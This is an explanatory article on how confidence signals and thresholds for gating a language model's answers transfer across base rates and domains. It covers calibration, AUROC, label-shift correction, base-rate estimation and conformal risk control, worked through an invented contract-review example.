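# How confidence thresholds and other correctness signals transfer across base rates and domains

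## What a confidence threshold is and what it means for one to transfer

A confidence threshold is a cut-off on a score that accompanies each answer from an AI system. The system acts on answers that score at or above the cut-off and holds back the rest. Developers usually choose the cut-off on one set of questions whose answers they know, then use it on other questions. The share of errors that gets past the cut-off can change if the new questions are harder or of a different kind, or if the grading rule is different.

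A company might use a large language model (a program that generates text piece by piece) to read supplier contracts and answer questions such as "What is the notice period?" Software gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. If the score is 0.75 or more, the answer goes straight into the company's database. If it is lower, an employee checks the answer against the contract. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) describes such a gate as a middle way between acting on every answer, which lets all the errors through, and reviewing every answer, which limits the system to the speed of its reviewers.

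*GLiDE* (2026), a paper on a small model for quick decisions, distinguishes this kind of deferral from abstention. In deferral, the operator applies a threshold after the model has answered, and can move it at any time. Abstention, which has no such threshold, is a behaviour the model learns in training, when "I don't know" is one of the available answers.

### Where the scores come from

Generating text does not produce a probability that the answer as a whole is correct, so developers use substitutes called confidence signals. A confidence signal is any number or flag used to predict whether an answer is correct.

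The token log-probability is computed from the probabilities a model already assigns to each token, a word or part of a word, as it writes. Averaging the logarithms of these probabilities and converting back gives their geometric mean, which is 0.6 for two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4. Multiplying them would give 0.36, and the product shrinks with every further token, so long answers would score low regardless of quality. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note in their survey, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, that averaging reduces this length effect without removing it.

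Stated confidence is even simpler, because the prompt just asks the model for a number. Another signal is agreement among samples, where the model answers the same question several times. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) defines this self-consistency score as the majority answer's share of the samples. If seven out of ten answers are the same, the score is 0.7, but computing it takes ten runs instead of one. Both signals work with commercial models that return only text.

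Counting identical answers misses agreement when the wording varies, as with "30 days" and "The notice period is thirty days". Semantic entropy therefore groups the samples by meaning before measuring how widely they scatter. Two answers share a group if each entails the other according to a separate language-inference model (*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, 2026). The entropy is zero when all samples fall into one group and grows as they spread over more. Because entropy measures uncertainty, a gate has to convert it to confidence. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses a conversion that gives a confidence of 1 at zero entropy and approaches 0 as entropy rises.

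A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token. Using a probe requires access to those numbers, and training it requires graded answers. The source data therefore affect a probe-based gate in two ways, since they are used both to train the probe and to choose the threshold.

A judge model is a language model prompted with a question and a proposed answer to produce a verdict or a probability that the answer is right. It is often the same model that proposed the answer, called a second time. One variant uses the probability the model assigns to the word "True" when the prompt asks whether the answer is right.

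The last type of signal, the rule-based flag, needs no model. In the contract example, a flag could mark any answer that contains a number absent from the contract. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (Ielanskyi, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2025) includes heuristics among its groups of methods and tests a simple one, the length of the answer. A yes-or-no flag has no threshold to tune, but like any other signal, it can fail more often on new material.

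### One hundred answers

Suppose the company's staff check 100 answers by hand, and the scores take only four values. All the numbers are invented.

| Score | Correct | Wrong | All | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 38 | 2 | 40 | 95% |
| 0.75 | 18 | 6 | 24 | 75% |
| 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 4 | 12 | 16 | 25% |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70% |

The base rate, the share of all answers that are correct, is 70%. It depends on the model, the questions and the grading, not on the gate. A gate at 0.75 accepts the 64 answers in the top two rows, so its coverage is 64%. Of these, 56 are correct, so the accepted accuracy is 87.5%. Much of the literature calls this precision. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) calls it selective accuracy, and *GLiDE* reports its complement, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, as selective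 risk.

Accepted accuracy depends on both the gate and the base rate. We can separate their effects by measuring how often the gate accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones. This gate accepts 56 of the 70 correct answers (80%) and 8 of the 30 wrong ones (27%). Statisticians call the first rate sensitivity or recall and the second the false positive rate. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio, here 3. The odds of being correct are 70 to 30 among all answers and 56 to 8 among accepted ones, which is three times as high.

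Those figures describe a single threshold, while the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the whole ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The table contains 70 × 30 = 2,100 such pairs. The correct answer scores higher in 1,580 of them and ties in 332, so the AUROC is (1,580 + 166) / 2,100, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

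The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the risk of ovarian cancer. Dividing every estimate by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although even a patient at very high risk would then appear to be safe.

Calibration is how closely the scores, read as probabilities, match the observed share of answers that are correct at each score. The invented scores are perfectly calibrated, since 95% of the answers at 0.95 are correct, 75% of those at 0.75, and so on. Researchers often summarise calibration with the expected calibration error. They sort the scores into bins, take the gap between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. For the invented scores,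 every gap is zero, so the expected calibration error is also zero.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. A correct answer with a score of 0.95 has a squared difference of 0.0025, while a wrong answer with the same score has one of 0.9025. The average over the whole table is 0.144.

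If all the scores are replaced with 0.70, the base rate, calibration is still perfect, because exactly 70% of the answers with that score are correct. But the score is now useless for gating. A threshold of 0.70 or lower accepts all 100 answers, and any higher threshold accepts none. The AUROC is 0.5, because every pair is a tie. The Brier score reflects the loss by rising to 0.21.

Murphy's decomposition, which Alves and Vermeersch apply to confidence scores, shows where the difference arises:

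Brier score = reliability error − resolution + uncertainty

The reliability error is the squared version of the calibration gap, and it is zero for both sets of scores. Uncertainty is the base rate times its complement, which is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21 for both. Resolution measures how far the share correct at each score is from the base rate. It is 0.066 for the original scores and zero for the constant one, so their Brier scores are 0.144 and 0.21. Because uncertainty depends only on the base rate, a Brier score can also differ between two datasets even if the signal is equally good on both.

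### Two ways to choose the threshold

The usual procedure starts with a target accuracy. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) describes it as finding the lowest threshold at which the accepted answers in a validation set reach the target, then applying that threshold unchanged to the test data. Suppose the target for the invented answers is 85%. Accepting every answer gives 70% accuracy, a threshold of 0.50 gives 79% (66 correct out of 84), and 0.75 is the first threshold to reach the target. Choosing the lowest threshold that reaches the target also leaves reviewers the fewest answers to read.

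The other way to set a threshold is to weigh the harm of a wrong decision against the benefit of a right one. Van Calster and colleagues favour this in medicine, where a 10% threshold for cancer risk means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each necessary one. Suppose a wrong entry in the contract database does three times as much harm as a right entry does good. Adding an entry then breaks even at a 75% chance of being correct, so the threshold is 0.75 without any tuning.

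The two thresholds are the same here but rest on different assumptions. The cost-based threshold makes sense only if an answer scored 0.75 has a 75% chance of being correct. The tuned threshold would work even with badly calibrated scores, as long as the new answers resemble the validation set.

### Three things that can transfer

The source is the data on which someone tuned a threshold or signal, and the target is the new data on which they use it. A clean test of transfer needs a frozen rule, meaning a signal, threshold and analysis fixed before anyone sees the target data. Applying a frozen rule to data that played no part in choosing it is a held-out replication. (Pre-registration, the practice of recording the plan in advance, lets outsiders verify that the rule really was frozen.)

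Saying that a threshold "transfers" can mean that the score still ranks answers well, that it can still be read as a probability, or that the fixed threshold still gives the same result, and any one of these can be true without the others.

If every score on the target were halved while the answers stayed the same, the ranking would transfer in full and the AUROC would still be 0.83. But an answer scored 0.475 would now have a 95% chance of being correct, and the gate at 0.75 would accept nothing. Anyone with graded answers from the target could fix this by rescaling the scores to their old values. However, as Alves and Vermeersch point out, a rescaling that preserves the order of the scores cannot improve a poor ranking. *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*, a guide to evidence for medical AI, warns that a model may rank patients well in a new setting and still give poor probabilities or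 unstable results at the threshold that matters.

In the reverse case, every answer gets a score of 0.70 on a target where 70% of answers are correct, so the score is calibrated but doesn't rank the answers. Even a calibrated score that ranks well does not determine the accuracy of the accepted answers. Suppose the gate accepts 20 target answers scored 0.95, of which 19 are correct, and 44 scored 0.75, of which 33 are correct. The scores are still calibrated, but the accepted accuracy is 52 out of 64, or 81%, below the 85% that the company wanted. A threshold on a calibrated score guarantees a minimum expected accuracy for the accepted answers, here 75%. How far their accuracy exceeds that minimum depends on the mix of scores.

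Accuracy at the threshold can also stay the same while the scores become less reliable. If the top two rows of the table swap scores, the 40 answers with 38 correct score 0.75 and the 24 answers with 18 correct score 0.95. A threshold of 0.75 still accepts the same 64 answers, with the same 8 errors, but the AUROC drops to 0.74 and the two scores no longer match the accuracy of their answers. An operator who tracked only the accuracy of accepted answers would not notice the change until the company raised the threshold to 0.95 for extra safety and accuracy fell to 75%.

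### Three things that can change

The base rate, the score distributions, or the definition of "correct" may change between source and target. The next table shows the gate at 0.75 applied to the original 100 answers and to three variations, which are also invented.

| | Base rate | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Coverage | Accepted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 70% | 56 of 70 (80%) | 8 of 30 (27%) | 64% | 87.5% |
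| Fewer correct answers | 40% | 32 of 40 (80%) | 16 of 60 (27%) | 48% | 67% |
| Higher scores for wrong answers | 70% | 56 of 70 (80%) | 15 of 30 (50%) | 71% | 79% |
| Stricter grading | 60% | 48 of 60 (80%) | 16 of 40 (40%) | 64% | 75% |

The second row is a base-rate shift. The share of correct answers falls, but the score distributions of correct and wrong answers each stay the same. Both acceptance rates are therefore unchanged, and Bayes' rule gives the new accepted accuracy. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) lists the names for this case in the literature, including prior probability shift, label shift and target shift. The condition is demanding because, even if the target contains more failures than the source, they must be failures of the same sort.

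In the third row, the base rate stays the same and the score distributions change. For example, the new contracts may have an unfamiliar layout, and the model may extract the wrong clause with high token probabilities. This is one form of domain shift, a change in the kind of question, format or material. A real domain shift seldom changes only the scores. A common textbook case is covariate shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), a paper on estimating how common each class is in new data, defines it as a change in the mix of inputs while the chance of each label for any given input stays the same. If the new mix has more of the questions that the model tends to get wrong, the base rate and the score distributions will generally both change.

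In the last row, the answers and their scores stay the same, but a stricter grader requires "30 days from the end of the month" where the model wrote "30 days". This grader fails ten answers that the first grader passed, which lowers the base rate by ten points. Eight of those ten scored above the threshold, so the acceptance rate of wrong answers rises from 27% to 40%. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* calls a change in the labels of unchanged inputs concept shift, and it would be a mistake to treat it as a base-rate shift.

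Grading rules vary between studies. Alves and Vermeersch accept an answer to a reading-comprehension question if it contains a reference answer, within a length limit, or if it scores at least 0.8 on a measure of word overlap. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) lists cut-offs that other researchers have used: 0.3 on one overlap measure, 0.5 on another, 0.9 on a measure of similarity in meaning, and in some papers a range from 0.1 to 1.0. Many studies instead use a judge model to grade answers. Ielanskyi and colleagues caution that its labels may change with the prompt, with the choice of judge, or when the same judge grades the same answer again.

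Random grading errors make a useful signal look less accurate than it is. Ielanskyi and colleagues derive that flipping each label with probability *p* turns an AUROC of *A* into *A*(1 − 2*p*) + *p*. On a dataset with as many wrong answers as correct ones, a grader that errs on a random tenth of the answers would reduce 0.83 to about 0.76. Errors that depend on the same property as the signal do more harm, because they can make a signal look better than it is. Santilli and colleagues give the example of length. The product of the token probabilities falls as an answer gets longer, and some overlap measures also give long answers lower scores, so the signal and grader agree partly because both penalise length. Some of the measured accuracy of a gate tuned with such a grader may come from that agreement, and would disappear under a grader that ignores length.

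## What theory says when only the base rate changes

When only the base rate changes, a gate still accepts the same fraction of correct answers and the same fraction of incorrect ones. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an accepted answer is correct are the new base-rate odds multiplied by the ratio of the first fraction to the second. A previously calibrated score can be recalibrated by multiplying its odds for every answer by the new base-rate odds divided by the old.

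Let *b* be the base rate, *s* the share of correct answers that the gate accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Of all answers, a share *b* × *s* is both correct and accepted, and a share (1 − *b*) × *f* is both wrong and accepted. Dividing the first by the second gives the odds that an accepted answer is correct:

odds after acceptance = *b*/(1 − *b*) × *s*/*f* = base-rate odds × likelihood ratio

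To turn odds back into a share, divide them by themselves plus one, so that odds of 4 become 4/5, or 80%.

Suppose a gate accepts 80% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Its likelihood ratio is 4, and the formula gives these results at four base rates:

| Base rate | Coverage | Accepted accuracy | Gain over base rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 31% | 21 points | 0.44 |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 30 points | 0.80 |
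| 73% | 64% | 92% | 19 points | 0.85 |
| 93% | 76% | 98% | 5 points | 0.88 |

At a base rate of 10%, the odds that an answer is correct are 1 to 9 before acceptance and 4 to 9 after it, so most accepted answers are wrong. If a developer tuned this gate on a benchmark with a base rate of 93% and then used it where the base rate is 10%, the error rate among accepted answers would rise from 2% to 69%, even though the signal would separate correct answers from wrong ones equally well in both settings.

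### Whether the gate beats the base rate

Psychologists encountered this problem when using cutting scores, the test-score thresholds for classifying patients. Meehl and Rosen (1955), in *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores*, argued that a test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone would. They complained that nobody could check this for most published tests because base rates were "virtually never reported".

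The gate in the table does not always pass their test. If accepting an answer counts as judging it correct, and withholding it counts as judging it wrong, the gate is right 80% of the time at every base rate. But calling every answer correct would be right 93% of the time at a base rate of 93%, and calling every answer wrong would be right 90% of the time at a base rate of 10%. The gate does better than these blanket judgements only at base rates between 20% and 80%. Drummond and Holte, in *Severe Class Imbalance*, likewise require classifiers for rare events to clearly outperform the trivial policy of always choosing the more common class.

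Counting correct decisions gives reviewing a correct answer the same weight as missing an error, which few operators would want. At a base rate of 93%, the gate sends 24 of every 100 answers to reviewers, who find between five and six errors, or one for every 4.3 reviews. The gate is worth having if a missed error costs the operator more than 4.3 reviews, even though it fails Meehl and Rosen's test. At a base rate of 50%, reviewers find one error for every 1.25 reviews.

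Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, shows that any reasonable table of costs for a yes-or-no decision reduces to a single probability threshold. The costs must all be measured from the same baseline, which is easy to get wrong, as Elkan shows with a well-known dataset on bank loans. In its cost table, refusing a good customer costs the bank 1 and refusing a bad one costs nothing, although the bank has the same money after either refusal. An operator would make the same mistake by treating a review as free whenever it uncovers an error.

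### Measures that move and measures that stay

A pure base-rate shift doesn't change measures that are calculated from correct and wrong answers separately, such as the two acceptance rates and the likelihood ratio. It doesn't change the AUROC either, because the AUROC compares a random correct answer with a random wrong one, regardless of how many there are of each.

The odds ratio also stays the same. It is the odds of being correct among accepted answers divided by the odds among withheld ones. For the gate above, it is 16 at every base rate. At 50%, for example, the odds are 4 to 1 among accepted answers and 1 to 4 among withheld ones.

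Accepted accuracy mixes the two groups, and so do measures built on it, such as F1, the harmonic mean of accepted accuracy and the acceptance rate of correct answers. F1 doubles from 0.44 to 0.88 between the top and bottom rows of the table. A high F1 may not mean that the gate is useful, because at a base rate of 93%, accepting every answer would give an F1 of 0.96.

Percentage-point gains over the base rate are just as hard to compare. The gain is 30 points in one row and 5 in another, and it peaks at 33 points when a third of all answers are correct. Two papers that report gains of 30 and 5 points may therefore have tested equally good signals on benchmarks of different difficulty.

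Calibration fails too, even though nothing about the signal has changed. In the contract example, the base rate falls from 70% to 40% while the score distributions stay fixed:

| Score | Share correct at a base rate of 70% | Share correct at a base rate of 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 95% | 84% |
| 0.75 | 75% | 46% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 22% |
| 0.25 | 25% | 9% |

The expected calibration error rises from zero to 0.21, and the Brier score rises from 0.144 to 0.203. Correcting the confidence scores for the new base rate would bring the Brier score down to 0.154. The remaining increase of 0.01 comes from the new mix of correct and wrong answers, and no rescaling can remove it.

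Readers can convert a published accepted accuracy to another base rate if the paper also gives its own base rate and coverage. Multiplying accepted accuracy by coverage gives the share of all answers that are both correct and accepted, and dividing that by the base rate gives the acceptance rate of correct answers. In the third row of the first table, this is 0.915 × 0.638 / 0.73 = 0.80. The acceptance rate of wrong answers is 0.085 × 0.638 / 0.27 = 0.20. With these two rates, the odds formula gives the accepted accuracy at any new base rate.

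### Correcting the score and the threshold

The odds formula works for a single score as well as for a whole gate. Each score has its own likelihood ratio, which is the share of correct answers that receive it divided by the share of wrong answers that do. If the score is calibrated on the source, the odds it implies equal the source's base-rate odds times this ratio. On the target, the ratio is the same and only the base-rate odds differ. Taking logarithms and subtracting one equation from the other removes the ratio:

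target log-odds = source log-odds + (log-odds of target base rate − log-odds of source base rate)

Suppose an answer scores 0.95 and the source has a base rate of 80%. The score implies odds of 19 to 1, and the base-rate odds are 4 to 1. If the target's base rate is 50%, its base-rate odds are 1 to 1, so the answer's odds fall by a factor of four, to 4.75 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.83. To have a 95% chance of being correct on the target, an answer needs source odds of 19 × 4 = 76 to 1, or a source score of about 0.987.

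The correction can also lower a threshold. If the base rate rises from 80% to 93%, a source score of 0.85 is enough for a 95% chance that the answer is correct. A company that kept its threshold at 0.95 would pay employees to review answers that already met its standard.

These thresholds set a minimum probability of being correct for each accepted answer, so an operator who wants 95% accuracy only on average can use a lower threshold.

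Elkan proves the correction as a theorem about true probabilities, with no assumption about how a classifier learned to estimate them. The proof requires only the ratio between how likely a given example is within the correct group and how likely it is within the wrong group. Neither likelihood is known, but the old probability and old base rate determine their ratio. Elkan stresses that the result is unusual, since nearly all machine-learning research of the time assumed that training and test data came from the same population. If the eventual base rate is unknown during training, Elkan suggests training on equal numbers of each class and correcting the probabilities later.

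In the contract example, an operator who skips this step keeps adding answers scored 0.75 after the base rate falls to 40%. Only 46% of those answers are then correct, below the 75% that the costs require, so adding them does more harm than good. The correct threshold on the old scale is 0.91, which leaves only the answers scored 0.95.

Many confidence signals are not calibrated, so the log-odds correction does not apply to them directly. The operator can still reuse the graded source answers by reweighting them. In the contract example, each correct answer would count as 40/70, or 0.57 of an answer, and each wrong one as 60/30, or two answers. The weighted source then has the target's base rate, and the operator can choose a threshold on it in the usual way. Here the weighted accepted accuracy is 67% at a threshold of 0.75 and 84% at 0.95, and no threshold reaches the 85% the company wanted.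 The likelihood ratio of the highest scores limits accepted accuracy, and that limit falls as the base rate falls.

Temperature scaling, a popular way to recalibrate neural networks, cannot make the correction either. For a single confidence score, it divides the log-odds by a constant, whereas a base-rate shift adds a constant to them. A score of 0.50 has log-odds of zero, so it stays at 0.50 whatever the divisor, although the share correct in the table above is 22%.

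### Estimating the base rate without labels

Every correction so far requires the target's base rate. The simplest way to estimate it is to grade a random sample of target answers. With 100 graded answers and a base rate of 40%, the standard error is about five percentage points. Two older methods estimate the base rate without grading any target answers.

The first uses the confusion matrix, a table of how often a classifier gives each output for each true class. For a gate, the outputs are "accept" and "withhold" and the classes are "correct" and "wrong". In the contract example, the gate at 0.75 accepts 80% of correct answers and 26.7% of wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 48% of the ungraded target answers. If the target's base rate is *b*, its coverage must be

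0.48 = 0.80 × *b* + 0.267 × (1 − *b*)

and solving for *b* gives 0.40. The drop in coverage from 64% to 48% is enough to reveal the drop in the base rate.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) develops this idea for classifiers with any number of classes. Its introductory example is a model trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays in August, when 0.1% of patients have the disease. In January the model flags 5% of patients. The true rate is probably higher, because a model trained when the disease was rare will tend to classify doubtful cases as negative.

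Their procedure has five steps:

1. Split the labelled source data in two and train the classifier on one half.
2. Run the classifier on the other half and tabulate its confusion matrix.
3. Run it on the unlabelled target data and record how often it gives each output.
4. Solve the resulting linear equations for a weight for each class, equal to its share of the target divided by its share of the source. Replace any negative weight with zero.
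5. Retrain the classifier, counting each source example according to its weight.

In the contract example, the weights are 0.57 and 2, as above. An operator who cannot retrain a commercial language model can stop after the fourth step and choose a new threshold using the weighted answers.

The method works even if the classifier is biased or uncalibrated, as long as the equations have a unique solution. For a gate, the two acceptance rates must differ, and the estimate is more accurate the further apart they are. Solving for *b* above involves dividing by 0.80 − 0.267 = 0.533, so a three-point error in the coverage becomes a nearly six-point error in the base rate. With acceptance rates of 55% and 45%, it would become a thirty-point error. Lipton and colleagues prove a general error bound that likewise grows as the classifier separates the classes less well, and that shrinks as the two samples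 get larger. If the equations are too close to having no unique solution, their algorithm sets every weight to one, which leaves the classifier unchanged.

The confusion-matrix method dates back to at least 1966, when epidemiologists used such an estimator, as Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002) already treated it as the standard procedure in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, and proposed an alternative that uses the scores themselves. In *The old EM algorithm for quantification learning*, Saerens and Decaestecker (2022) recalled that their idea came from classifying the pixels of remote-sensing images by land cover, where the shares of forest, farmland and city vary from one image to the next.

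Their algorithm is an instance of expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between estimating missing labels and estimating the quantity that depends on them. For a confidence score, it runs as follows:

1. Take the source base rate as a first guess at the target base rate.
2. Correct every target score for the current guess, using the log-odds formula.
3. Average the corrected scores, and make the average the new guess.
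4. Repeat the second and third steps until the guess stops changing.

In the contract example, the first guess is 70%. The uncorrected scores of the target answers average 61%, which becomes the second guess. Correcting the original scores for a base rate of 61% lowers their average to 54%, and the next rounds give 49% and 46%. The guesses keep falling, by less each round, towards 40%, where the average of the corrected scores equals the guess.

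Saerens and colleagues compared the two methods on artificial data. They trained neural networks on 1,000 cases split equally between two classes, then applied them to test sets in which the share of one class ranged from 10% to 90%. When the true share was 10%, the EM estimate averaged 14.7% and the confusion-matrix estimate 18.1%. Both erred towards the 50% share in the training data. Even so, correcting the outputs with the EM estimate raised classification accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% achieved with the true share. Correcting them with the confusion-matrix estimate raised it to 93.1%.

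They then tried three medical datasets with a true share of 20%. EM estimated the share at 24.8% for diabetes, 18.0% for breast cancer and 24.6% for liver disorders, while the confusion matrix gave 31.3%, 26.2% and 21.5%. The EM correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 76.3% for diabetes, but by less than a percentage point for breast cancer, where accuracy was already 91.3%.

If the base rate has not changed, correcting the classifier's outputs can only add noise. Saerens and colleagues found that this slightly reduced accuracy, and they advise correcting the outputs only after a statistical test shows a significant change. Lipton and colleagues give similar advice. Their test compares the classifier's outputs on source and target data, which is much easier than comparing the inputs when these are images with thousands of pixels.

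The EM algorithm depends more on calibration than the confusion-matrix method does, because it treats each score as a probability. In *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation*, Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) therefore recalibrated the scores on held-out source data before applying EM. In their experiments on digits, photographs and retinal scans, EM then outperformed the method of Lipton and colleagues, provided the recalibration included a constant for each class as well as a temperature. With only two classes, this form of recalibration amounts to Platt scaling, which fits a straight line to the log-odds. Temperature scaling alone often left the average score for a class different from that class's share of the examples.

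Such a bias can make EM find a shift where there is none. Suppose an overconfident score averages 0.80 on a source where 70% of answers are correct. If the target is identical and EM starts with a base rate of 70%, its next estimate will be 80%. Alexandari and colleagues avoid this by using the average calibrated score on the source, here 0.80, as the source base rate. EM then keeps its initial estimate and leaves the scores unchanged. They also showed that the likelihood EM maximises is concave, so it can't stop at an estimate that is only locally the best, as Saerens and colleagues had warned it might.

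### The assumption that all of these methods share

The odds formula, the corrected threshold and both estimators all assume a pure base-rate shift, in which the score distributions for correct and for wrong answers stay fixed. Lipton and colleagues assume that the inputs keep their distribution within each class, and prove that the outputs of any fixed classifier then do too. For a gate, it is enough that its two acceptance rates stay the same, however the questions have changed.

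Lipton and colleagues defend the assumption for medical diagnosis by arguing that diseases cause symptoms. An epidemic brings more patients with pneumonia, but they cough and run fevers like earlier patients. The assumption also holds when someone builds a dataset by sampling separately from each class, as in a study that recruits equal numbers of sick and healthy people. Saerens, Lipton and their colleagues created the shifts in their experiments this way, by changing how many examples of each class they drew from the same pool. Their results therefore show how well the estimators work when the assumption is true, but are not evidence that it is true elsewhere.

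Some violations can be detected without labels. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the source data to the estimated target class shares and checking whether the result matches the target data. In the contract example, the expected shares of target answers at the four scores, from highest to lowest, are about 26%, 22%, 26% and 26%. If the observed shares differ from these by more than chance allows, something other than the base rate has changed. The check usually needs at least three score levels. With only "accept" and "withhold", some base rate fits any coverage between the two acceptance rates, so the check can detect a violation only when coverage falls outside that range. It also cannot detect a stricter grader, because the scores stay the same.

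The causal argument for diagnosis is weaker for a language model's answers, because being correct does not cause a high score the way pneumonia causes a cough. A question's difficulty can affect both correctness and score, and Lipton and colleagues concede that the assumption is at best an approximation when an unobserved factor affects both the input and the label. For example, if an unfamiliar contract layout raises the scores of wrong answers, the gate's coverage might rise from 64% to 71%. The confusion-matrix method would then estimate a base rate of 83%, although the true rate is still 70%.

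## What theory says when the questions change too

A harder benchmark rarely produces a pure base-rate shift, because it usually contains more difficult questions. Both the correct and the wrong answers then come from a different mix of questions than before, so neither group is likely to keep its old score distribution.

Suppose a gate handles easy and hard questions. The model answers 95% of the easy ones correctly, and the gate accepts 90% of its correct answers to them and 50% of its wrong ones. On hard questions the model is right 40% of the time, and the gate accepts 50% of its correct answers and 20% of its wrong ones. Easy questions make up 80% of the source but only 30% of the target. (These numbers are invented, like those in the contract example.)

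| | Easy only | Hard only | Source (80% easy) | Target (30% easy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 95% | 40% | 84% | 56.5% |
| Correct answers accepted | 90% | 50% | 86% | 70% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 50% | 20% | 28% | 21% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Coverage | 88% | 32% | 77% | 49% |
| Accepted accuracy | 97% | 62.5% | 94% | 81% |

Out of 10,000 source answers, the gate accepts 7,240 correct ones and 440 wrong ones. Out of 10,000 target answers, it accepts 3,965 correct ones and 915 wrong ones. Accuracy among accepted answers falls from 94% to 81%, and the overall acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers both fall. All of this happens with no change within either type of question. The acceptance rates fall because easy questions supply 90% of the correct answers on the source but 50% on the target, and their share of the wrong answers drops from 25% to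 3%.

The pooled likelihood ratios are higher than the ratio for either type of question alone. The gate accepts easy questions more often, and the model gets them right more often, so part of the gate's apparent accuracy comes from separating easy questions from hard ones. That doesn't help on a benchmark where all the questions are equally hard, so a signal that looked strong on a mixed benchmark will look weaker there.

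An operator who mistook this for a base-rate shift might still predict the accepted accuracy well if they knew the true target base rate. The odds formula then predicts 80%, close to the actual 81%, because the two acceptance rates happen to fall by similar proportions. But it predicts a coverage of 61%, while the actual coverage is 49%. If the operator has to estimate the base rate from the coverage, using the confusion-matrix method, the estimate is 36%, while the true rate is 56.5%, and the predicted accepted accuracy is 64%.

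### Three assumptions and the corrections they permit

The right correction depends on what has stayed the same.

| Kind of change | What stays the same | What the operator needs from the target | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-rate shift | The scores of correct answers and the scores of wrong answers | The base rate, or ungraded scores to estimate it from | Adjust the odds, or reweight correct and wrong source answers |
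| Covariate shift | The chance that an answer is correct, given the question and the score | Ungraded questions, to see how the mix has changed | Reweight source answers by kind of question |
| Changed meaning | Neither of these | Graded answers | Choose the threshold again |

The example above is a covariate shift. The operator can correct for it by counting each easy source answer as 0.3/0.8, or 0.375 of an answer, and each hard one as 0.7/0.2, or 3.5 answers. The weighted source then gives an accepted accuracy of 81%, which matches the target. If that is too low, the operator could withhold answers to all hard questions, which would raise accepted accuracy to 97% and cut coverage to 26%.

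Scores can stay calibrated under a covariate shift. If an answer scored 0.95 has a 95% chance of being correct whatever the question, it still does when the mix of questions changes. Applying the odds correction would then make the scores wrong. If the base rate fell from 70% to 40%, the correction would lower that score to 0.84, although 95% of such answers would still be correct. The score in the easy-and-hard example lacks this property, because an accepted answer has a 97% chance of being correct if the question is easy and a 62.5% chance if it is hard.

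Assuming base-rate shift makes sense in cases like medical diagnosis, where the label produces the input. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift*, associate covariate shift with cases where the input produces the label. A language model's answers seem closer to the second case, since the question comes before the answer.

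Neither correction works if the same question and score now imply a different chance of being correct. A stricter grader or an update to the model can cause this. Kinds of questions that never appeared in the source create much the same problem in practice, because there are no source answers to reweight.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that attach guarantees to a model's output without assuming that its scores are calibrated. For each question, it returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. In conformal prediction, "coverage" means this probability, which is unrelated to the coverage of a gate.

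Suppose an operator has 99 graded multiple-choice questions and wants a 90% guarantee. The simplest version works as follows:

1. For each graded question, measure how badly the right answer fits the model's prediction, for example as one minus the probability that the model gave it.
2. Sort the 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
3. For a new question, return every option whose number is at or below the cut-off.

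The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the 99 old questions and the new one is equally likely. The new question's number is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. Exchangeability holds when all the questions are drawn independently from one population, but it generally fails when the old and new questions come from benchmarks with different mixes of questions.

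A gate returns one answer or none, so conformal risk control fits it better. As *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) explains, this method bounds the expected value of a loss if the loss is bounded and moves in only one direction as the setting changes. For a gate, the loss could be 1 when a wrong answer is accepted and 0 otherwise, so raising the threshold never increases it. The method picks the lowest threshold at which the number of wrong accepted answers plus one, divided by the number of graded answers plus one, is within the limit. In the contract example with a limit of 10%, the threshold of 0.75 qualifies at 9/101, or 8.9%, but 0.50 is too low because it gives 19/101, or 18.8%.

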